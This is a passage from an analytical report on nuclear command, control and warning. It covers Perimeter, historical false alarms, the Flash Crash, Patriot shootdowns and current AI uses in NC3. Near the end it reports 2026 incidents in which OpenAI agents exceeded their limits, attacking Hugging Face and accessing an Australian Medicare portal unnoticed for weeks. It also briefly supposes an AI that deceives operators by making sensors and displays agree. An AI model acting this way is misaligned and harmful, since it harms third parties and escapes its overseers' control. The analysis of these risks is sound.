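The Pentagon's rules reflect the always-never dilemma, the tension between firing on every real order and never firing on a false one. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines "use control" as measures that both allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A more recent department directive requires officials to consider how safety, security and control affect one another before making decisions about any of them.

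Requiring a second officer, lock or key makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes a real order more likely to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one officer in 1,000 would fire without an order and one in 50 would fail to fire on a real order. If two officers must act together, and each acts independently of the other, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but the chance that the crew fails to carry out a real order roughly doubles, to one in 25. The protection is weaker when the officers' errors are not independent. For example, two officers who receive the same convincing false order are likely to make the same mistake.

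Military commanders have often worried more about weapons failing to fire than about weapons firing when they should not. When Congress and the weapons laboratories pressed for coded locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The word "permissive" in "permissive action link" (PAL) replaced an earlier name that sounded more restrictive. Blair, the former launch officer, later alleged that American silo missiles had once had a launch code of eight zeros, which would have made the code almost useless as a barrier. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) replied that the story confuses PALs with a different control system.

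The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) states the strongest form of the "always" requirement, which is that deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that American forces can strike under any circumstances. Those circumstances include the death of the president. If only a state's leaders can order a launch, an enemy has a reason to attack them first, in what planners call a decapitating strike.

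One solution is to let people other than the national leader launch. Blair (2014) describes declassified documents, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, in which successive American presidents gave senior and mid-grade generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would not do this, according to Blair, because it was unacceptable in a political culture of tight central control. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built the "dead hand" apparatus, which he says automated retaliation.

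The always/never trade-off can therefore pull a state towards automation. A machine would not mutiny or lose its nerve, and its designers could place it where a decapitating strike might miss it. A government that trusted the machine might expect both fewer unauthorised launches and fewer failures to fire. But some of the people who fail to fire in the calculation above would be officers who had correctly suspected a mistake, and automating the crew would remove them too.

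### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The closest precedent for giving a machine a role in launching nuclear weapons is Perimeter, a Soviet system that became ready for service in the mid-1980s. Hoffman explains in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders feared American missiles could kill them within minutes. They wanted to be sure the country could retaliate even if nobody in Moscow was left to give the order.

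Its best-known part is a set of command rockets, which carry radio equipment instead of nuclear warheads. As the rockets fly over the country, they send launch orders to the missiles below. Podvig says they could reach individual silos without going through any intermediate level of command. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts a launch from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, on 13 November 1984. About forty minutes later, a large intercontinental missile took off from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded the launch, but it seemed ordinary at the time.

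Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the sequence from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had worked on the system:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. It is normally off.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors find signs of an explosion, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down.
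4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If the duty officers decide to launch, the command rockets take off and order the surviving missiles to fire.

Podvig's account is similar. The preliminary command would authorise a reserve command post to issue a launch order, but only if nuclear explosions had occurred and both the leadership and the General Staff's central post had been lost. According to a description published by Daily Kos (2009), an American political blog, three or four duty officers sit in a buried concrete globe outside Moscow with a checklist of the same three conditions: the switch is on, communications are cut, and sensors show nuclear strikes. The agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, since Podvig cites Yarynich's book for much of the procedure and Thompson interviewed Yarynich.

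Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning no longer had to choose between firing at once and risking death before giving the order. The leader could instead switch the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack was real. Thompson quotes one explanation that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Perimeter is therefore an awkward precedent for the flash-war argument, because it automated part of retaliation to let people wait and required explosions on the ground before it could lead to a launch.

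#### How automatic it was

The main dispute is over step 4. Korobushin told his interviewers in December 1992 that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles if every command centre and leader had been destroyed. Light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. When they asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said it was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis.

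Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted Korobushin nine months later. In interview notes also published by Hines and colleagues, Surikov says that he and his staff designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two senior officials approved the idea. He says that Marshal Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and that the trigger "was never realized".

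Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report the same disagreement among other witnesses. General Andrian Danilevich said that Soviet planners had explored automatic triggers but stopped because the triggers seemed too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the trigger was in place, for use only in a crisis. The interviewers wrote up both the Korobushin and Surikov conversations from notes, so either the witnesses or the interviewers could have confused a design with a working system.

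A document from 1985 is better evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary it was on, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), which published an extract from the document, concludes that the Soviet Union never built this system and that Perimeter has no automatic response. Podvig, who runs the project, repeated in 2025 that Soviet command and control had never operated in a fully automatic mode.

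Belyakov's complaint fits Surikov's account well and would be odd if a fully automatic system had already been working in 1985. The complaint doesn't rule out that engineers added one later, before Korobushin spoke. More likely, the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system and kept the duty officers.

Those officers may have had little room for judgement, though Podvig says that no outsider knows how much autonomy they would have had. The three people in the bunker would technically have been in the loop, but their instructions were to launch if their telephone lines were dead and their instruments showed nuclear explosions. They would have had no way to ask whether the lines had failed for some other reason, and they would have known that their superiors expected them to fire. So although they would have been a real safeguard against a plainly absurd reading, they would have offered only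 weak protection against a set of faults that looked like a nuclear attack.

#### Its present state

In 2009 Thompson told ABC News (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*) that Perimeter was still in place, on lower alert than in the Cold War. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it was operational. In the summer of 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" as a threat in a public quarrel with President Trump, who said on 1 August that he had ordered two submarines to move in response. None of these statements establishes whether Russia has modernised the sensors, changed the role of the duty officers or added any AI.

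### British letters and American rockets

Britain prepares for an attack that destroys its government by having each new prime minister write sealed instructions to the commanders of its missile submarines. A commander would open the letter only after concluding that such an attack had happened. It might tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use personal judgement or join an ally's forces. The submarine can stay hidden while its officers look for signs that the government survives, so they have little need to decide instantly. But the system depends on the crew being able to fire without a code from London, so Britain has in effect accepted a weaker technical lock in exchange for keeping people in charge of retaliation.

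The American Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, looked more like Perimeter. Its missiles carried radio transmitters that could broadcast a launch order to nuclear forces if other links had failed. But no sensor could start the process. Surviving commanders had to decide whether to launch, and people had to record the order and fire the rocket.

British prime ministers decide before a war what should happen, and a submarine commander later judges whether the conditions have been met. Soviet leaders could hand the decision to the duty officers by switching Perimeter on. An AGI in place of the commander or the duty officers would have to judge whether the government was gone, with few sources of information and no one to consult. Soviet designers limited that judgement to a short list of physical conditions. A general-purpose system that weighed many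 kinds of evidence might detect a false alarm that a checklist would miss, but its owners would find it much harder to predict when it would launch.

### Replacing old equipment with software

Much of the US nuclear command system is old and is being replaced. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026), a report on AI and this modernisation, calls the work long overdue. Until 2019, part of the system that passed messages to American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Such equipment is slow and hard to repair, but it has few connections that an outsider could use to reach it.

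The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* warns that new digital parts could create more problems than they solve. It says an intruder could interfere with command systems, imitate an attack in the early warning system, or cut the communications that keep weapons under control. It also cites the US Government Accountability Office, which found "mission critical cyber vulnerabilities" in nearly all the weapons the Pentagon was developing. That finding covers American weapons in general, so it is a reason to expect flaws in new nuclear systems but does not identify specific ones.

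Shared software can also weaken barriers without anyone breaking in. Two old systems that cannot exchange data are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but if engineers run both on common software, one bad update could affect both. Software also makes it easier to change people's role in a launch. To remove a crew who turn keys by hand, a government has to rebuild equipment and retrain people, and many officials would know. If people approve a launch by pressing a button on a screen, a change of settings might be enough to remove that step.

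Modernisation could also strengthen the barriers. New systems can authenticate messages better, record who did what and detect faults that would go unnoticed in old equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2020) treats the effect of AI and other new technologies on "legacy" command systems as a still-open and urgent question. It also notes that nuclear states' systems are technically dissimilar and have no common standards of performance, so a safeguard found in the American system may have no equivalent elsewhere.

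### What outsiders cannot check

Official accounts explain what each barrier is for but, for good reason, leave out most of how it works. Bellovin writes that PALs "supposedly" cannot be bypassed and that their history is not fully documented. Podvig finds almost no documentary evidence about Soviet accidents and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) urges nuclear states to be more open about their fail-safe mechanisms.

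Even people with full access may not understand the whole system. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* reports that General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2019 that he was confident the American command system worked but did not understand why or how. He told Congress that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force, which is strong evidence of reliability in peacetime. However, Nautilus argues that the military's testing methods may overstate how well the system would work in war, and that this could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons.

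If the head of the nuclear forces cannot say why the present system works, probably no one can be sure which part a new AI component might disturb. Outsiders are in a worse position because a state could connect new software to its warning system without changing any safeguard it has described in public.

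## Past incidents: nuclear false alarms and fast automated failures

Early warning systems have produced false reports of attack since they came into service, and so far people have rejected each one before anyone launched a weapon. Outsiders cannot test a nuclear command system, but they can study how long people took to reject these reports and what evidence they used. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether people can catch a machine's mistake in time.

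The best official count covers January 1979 to June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the telephone conferences that American command posts held about unusual data. There were 3,703 routine calls and another 147 to evaluate something that might have been heading for North America. Four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the missile attack conference, which brings in the president. The National Security Archive has since published new information on such calls going back to 1977.

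A sensitive warning system will produce some false alarms. Infrared satellites can misidentify natural events as missile exhaust, and tuning them to ignore all such events would risk missing a real launch. One of the four serious cases began with real missiles, which the Soviet Union had fired from submarines in a training exercise. In another, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile.

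### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the warning came with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon.

Planners counted on at least 15 minutes of warning from this radar. The system predicted no impact points for the supposed missiles, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a once-secret history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack even less likely.

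Popular accounts are more dramatic than the official history. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Wright notes that some sources describe calm checking and others something like panic. The official history is probably more reliable, although it has only a few sentences on the incident.

The radar at Thule had been in service for less than a week. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, the Air Force had asked for a system that could reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects. Thule's tracking radar, which was supposed to reduce false alarms, was not finished until July 1961. Engineers learned from a live warning system that they needed to filter out the moon, and they soon found a way to do it.

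If SAC had believed the warning, it would probably have sent its bombers into the air. That would have been dangerous, especially if Soviet radars had detected them. But the United States had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1960, and commanders would have had hours to recall the bombers.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss on sight. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes screens showing an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, much as planners expected a real attack to look.

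In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Odom forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report on the incident to President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and in the Pentagon war room noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute, and that the military had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers outside NORAD could make this comparison because some sensors sent data directly to them as well as through NORAD's computers.

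By then the military had already begun to respond. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts conflict over whether the nuclear forces went on alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised their alert level, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists describes bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown had better access to the facts but also a reason to reassure the president. According to a later National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

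The National Security Archive explains that the false warning came from software for testing NORAD's computers, whose data somehow passed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), then the commander of NORAD, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers at the time reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and UPI (2019) still says the warning system misidentified a drill as a real attack.

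Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests but did not get the money. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, had also warned about serious problems in NORAD's new computer system, but the Air Force accepted the system two months before the false alarm.

If the officers had missed the mismatch with the sensors, the next step would have been a conference with President Carter. The late 1970s were a bad time for such a mistake because launch under attack was becoming an established option in American war plans. Blair thought this weakened an older safeguard, the practice of confirming that an attack was really in progress before responding.

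### A faulty chip, 1980

Seven months later a different fault caused another series of alarms. NORAD's computers continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

An episode on 28 May 1980 lasted six seconds, and the one on 3 June lasted about half an hour. This timeline combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

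| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number has risen; it quickly reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon war room's display shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a conference |
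| Shortly afterwards | 220 land-based missiles appear, all marked as having already landed |
| During the threat assessment conference | NORAD confirms that there is no attack; Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The display also indicated that 220 missiles had landed, but no one had noticed any impacts.

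The duty officer in the war room called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the procedure, calling that conference also required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong and stayed up for several hours. This small example of tight coupling involved only people following instructions.

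NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles because they received data by another route. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to everyone else, so it learned of the problem when SAC telephoned. Engineers then added a software check to catch a repeat. When the same fault appeared on 6 June, the check missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms could cause officers to ignore a real warning.

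The military responded by adding independent checks. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line test. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the sensors before alerting the bombers. GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures, although Brown had told Carter in July 1980 that testers could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

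Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. That seems right for the incident as it happened, because senior leaders would still have had to take several more steps. The National Security Archive describes a counterargument by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these cases as accidents in complex organisations. He argued that American officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse. Hart and Goldwater themselves questioned whether staff busy tracing false data could have handled a real attack that followed it.

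Soviet officers might also have reacted to the American alert. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert could appear on Soviet warning systems and set off a chain reaction, which would be the human equivalent of a flash war. One official would not rule it out and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

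#### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounted the best-known story from these alarms. He wrote that William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski with a phone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski believed the United States had to strike back, and he was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

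Gates places this story in the 1979 alarm, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes other differences between accounts of that episode. The later date fits the timings somewhat better, because three calls are hard to fit into the 1979 alarm, which Brown says lasted less than six minutes. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom saying he monitored the Pentagon's conference call on 3 June.

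Whatever its date, this incident is the most worrying evidence in the American record for the advice route. The duty officers had sensor displays and doubted the warning early, but Brzezinski was told over the telephone how many missiles had been reported. By Gates's account, he had settled on retaliation before he knew whether the missiles existed. However, Gates heard the story from Brzezinski later, and a president woken by that call might have asked more questions.

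### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he took about five minutes to decide that the alarm was probably false.

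Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, although he later admitted that he had not been certain. He doubted the warning partly because Soviet officers expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, but they could not have detected missiles so soon after launch, so the lack of confirmation proved little at first. In a 2013 interview with the BBC, he recalled waiting 23 minutes before he knew that nothing had happened. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

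Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report to his superiors, who could pass the warning to the General Staff and the country's leaders. He had no power to launch missiles, and nobody ordered him to, although many retellings say that he refused to launch Soviet missiles or disobeyed an order to do so.

If Petrov had endorsed the alarm, those leaders might have had around ten minutes to consider it before the first supposed impact. Under the procedure that Podvig describes, they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and none would have come. If the aim was to fire on warning, as General Korobushin said, the alarm would have been far more dangerous. Nobody can say which procedure the leaders would have followed that night. Petrov removed one serious risk, but other people and procedures could also have stopped the satellite warning from leading to war.

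The timing makes Petrov's judgement more impressive. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders were worried about a surprise attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" in 1983. The alarm is therefore evidence that people can reject a warning even in a tense period. It is only one case, though, and most of the account comes from Petrov himself.

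### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a real rocket, unlike in the American and Soviet alarms above, where the supposed missiles did not exist. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from an island off northern Norway to study the aurora. On radar it resembled a missile fired by an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

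The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on. Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. The officers ruled out an attack by tracking the rocket's path, since a second sensor would only have confirmed that there was a rocket.

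People still disagree about how dangerous this was. Relations between Russia and the United States were good, one missile would have been an odd way to begin a war, and Yeltsin mentioned the episode to reporters the next day. But Russian planners had considered that an attack might open with a submarine missile exploding high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radars. If the rocket's path had stayed ambiguous for a few more minutes, Yeltsin would have had to choose between launching and waiting. Either a better algorithm for interpreting radar data or a clerk passing on the letter from Norway might have ruled out an attack sooner.

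### Faster than the operators

In the nuclear false alarms, people had between five and thirty minutes to resolve the situation. The stock market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 unfolded faster. In a joint report, the American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced it to an already volatile market and a large investor's program for selling 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate according to trading volume, regardless of price.

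High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them to one another. That raised the volume of trading, which led the original program to sell faster. The price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, and the fall briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value.

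At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. A person could hardly have noticed the problem and chosen a remedy that quickly, so the safeguard had to be another machine with a simple rule. But the pause covered only the futures. Some individual shares kept falling because many firms' programs had also stopped trading to let staff look at the situation, which left few buyers. Some trades went through at a cent a share. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

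The Flash Crash is good evidence for the flash-war claim that automated systems can trigger one another before people can intervene. The way it was stopped applies less well to war. One exchange had authority over every trader in its market, so it could pause all trading and then restart it. No one has that authority over two hostile states, and each would be reluctant to pause while it suspected that the other might not. A missile strike also can't be cancelled afterwards.

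On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile designed to home in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to connect fully to other units. The inquiry thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

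On 2 April a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the military had trained operators to trust its software. Its designers had intended it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Trained people were supervising these weapons but did not prevent the aircraft from being shot down. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot crew had a minute to decide, one main source of information, and a reason to believe that waiting could kill them. NORAD's officers in 1979 had almost six times as long, could check separate sensors, and could not have fired a missile themselves. The comparison suggests that human supervision offers little protection without time and independent evidence. A president who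 believes that missiles are about to destroy the silos is under the same pressure as the Patriot crew, but has a few more minutes and far more advice.

### AI agents outside their limits, 2026

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Two incidents in 2026 show how long owners can take to notice that an agent has exceeded its limits.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

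The other case took longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about the access in August, six to eleven weeks later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

Both delays occurred because the agents' owner did not know there was anything to stop, regardless of how quickly the agents worked. That lack of awareness is the main danger in the intrusion route, so these cases are more relevant to it than the Flash Crash.

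But ordinary internet services are a weak guide to nuclear command. They accept connections from strangers all day, so an intruder is hard to spot. A nuclear network is supposed to admit very few users, and an intruder who got in would still need valid codes and a crew willing to act on them. Warning centres also have staff on duty at all hours to question what appears on their screens, whereas no one at OpenAI had to judge each action within three minutes.

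Secrecy could also make problems harder to discover. Hugging Face was able to disclose the attack before OpenAI had traced it because the victim was a separate organisation with its own records. A military network has few independent parties who would notice something odd and be free to say so. In June 1980, NORAD didn't know it was sending out false warnings until SAC called, and both commands belonged to the same military and were watching for signs of trouble.

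### How much the record can prove

People rejected all five of the best-known nuclear false alarms, but five cases rule out very little. If each had carried a 45 per cent chance of ending in disaster, all five would still have ended safely about one time in twenty. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, because we know what the officers did and how many steps remained. Hart and Goldwater's 147 possible threats look more reassuring, but the same arithmetic allows a risk of about 2 per cent for each, which would be intolerable over decades.

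Survivorship bias also distorts the record. A false alarm that led to full nuclear war might have left no archives and few historians, so researchers can study only the crises that ended without one. The bias is weaker for smaller disasters. A single mistaken launch would have left many witnesses, so its absence from the record is evidence that the safeguards worked. Governments may still be keeping other near misses secret, particularly outside the United States.

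Several of the errors were also easy to catch on inspection. Radar returns from the moon gave no impact points, and the faulty chip produced nonsensical data. Only the 1979 test data resembled a well-planned attack, and they didn't match the sensor readings because nobody had designed them to deceive operators. An adversary, or an AI that meant to deceive, would have a strong reason to make the displays and sensors agree.

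In every incident where people successfully intervened, the system was only advising them. No state is known to have given an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and none of these incidents involved one, so there is no past case of people having to stop such a system after it had decided to fire. The closest cases are the Patriot shootdowns, in which the human supervisors failed to prevent the firing.

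## Where AI is used in nuclear and military systems now

American nuclear warning has relied on automation since the 1950s, but specialists disagree about whether the country's nuclear command system contains any AI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. He is a retired general who once ran Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance data. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, some from government, who broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the system, mainly early warning and signals processing.

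Most of this disagreement seems to come from different definitions of "AI". The workshop included "classic" AI, in which programmers write the rules, such as reporting a launch if a heat source is bright enough and moves in a certain way. A machine-learning system finds its own patterns in training data, so its designers cannot list in advance everything that will trigger it. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are machine-learning systems that generate text. According to the workshop report, the United States uses classic AI at several points in its nuclear forces and is probably exploring machine learning, while its plans for language models are unclear. Shanahan appears to mean the newer kinds, in which case both accounts can be right.

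### The inventory

Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff, wrote a function-by-function survey for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Two months earlier, the Federation published a study of NC3 modernisation by Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) is a technical primer for the Institute for Security and Technology. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) covers newer warning projects. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp discussed the Pentagon's priorities with War on the Rocks in 2026.

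All of them worked from unclassified material. Mishra and Reiner also sometimes go from saying what a technique can do to saying what it does in NC3. For example, they write that language-processing software "could be and often" is applied to communications there, but they name no system that does it. The table therefore marks a use as confirmed only if a source describes it as operating, planned if someone is developing it or has announced it, and inferred if a writer reasons from what the technology could do.

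| Function | What the software does | Kind of software | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Filters radar clutter and picks out missile exhaust (Hays) | Rule-based | Confirmed |
| Early warning | Combines data from several command centres (Federation of American Scientists) | Rule-based | Confirmed |
| Early warning | Separates real missile tracks from false ones (Agahi) | Machine learning | Planned; in development in 2024 |
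| Intelligence analysis | Does the first sorting of satellite images (Long) | Machine learning | Confirmed |
| Targeting | Supplies sorted images to the people who choose targets (Long) | Machine learning | Confirmed |
| Cyber defence | Protects nuclear command networks (Scharre and Depp) | Not specified | Planned; work under way |
| Communications | Finds new paths for orders when links fail (Long) | Machine learning | Inferred |
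| Planning | Works out bomber routes (Long) | Older modelling tools | Confirmed; AI version inferred |
| Maintenance | Predicts equipment failures (Mishra and Reiner) | Machine learning | Inferred for specific nuclear systems |
| Decision support | Recommends options to a president (Long) | Language model or similar | Inferred |

No public source reports an American AI system that can order or carry out a nuclear launch.

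### Sensors and early warning

Rule-based software has been used in air defence and missile warning for decades. SAGE, an air-defence network begun in the early 1950s, used large computers to track aircraft by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Missile-warning radars needed automatic processing because their returns were too cluttered for operators to sort unaided, and by the 1970s satellites could automatically distinguish missile exhaust from other heat. Software has therefore shaped what warning crews see from the start. The false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980 all happened in systems of this kind.

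A newer system called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD. Before, the data stayed in separate systems and nobody could see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as an improvement to nuclear early warning. But showing what is in the sky is different from making the judgement that warning crews make in three minutes, and Mishra and Reiner do not show that the crews rely on Pathfinder for that judgement.

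Several projects aim to reduce false alarms. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. Hays notes that AI might also learn to recognise reflected sunlight, which caused the alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983.

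Agahi suggests that AI could also spot faulty equipment from odd patterns in sensor readings. This would not have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, which corrupted NORAD's messages rather than the sensor data.

Long thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated process. He notes that the software could learn from extensive records of past missile launches. This is a good reason to expect it to distinguish a missile from a reflection, but less reason to expect it to distinguish an attack from a test, because the records contain almost no attacks. Agahi similarly argues that judging whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that the software may lack.

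One remedy would be to give the software more context. Long suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness or submarine patrols. But this would make the evidence less independent. If analysts already feared an attack, their reports would raise the software's estimate, which would then seem to confirm their fears, much as happened with the KGB's VRYAN program.

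### Targets, plans and advice

Machine learning has advanced furthest in sorting images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency receives more satellite pictures than its staff can review, so software does much of the initial review. Long says most American military targeting, nuclear or not, relies on these images, so AI already has a part in nuclear planning. He reports no risky results so far and thinks better image analysis could prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

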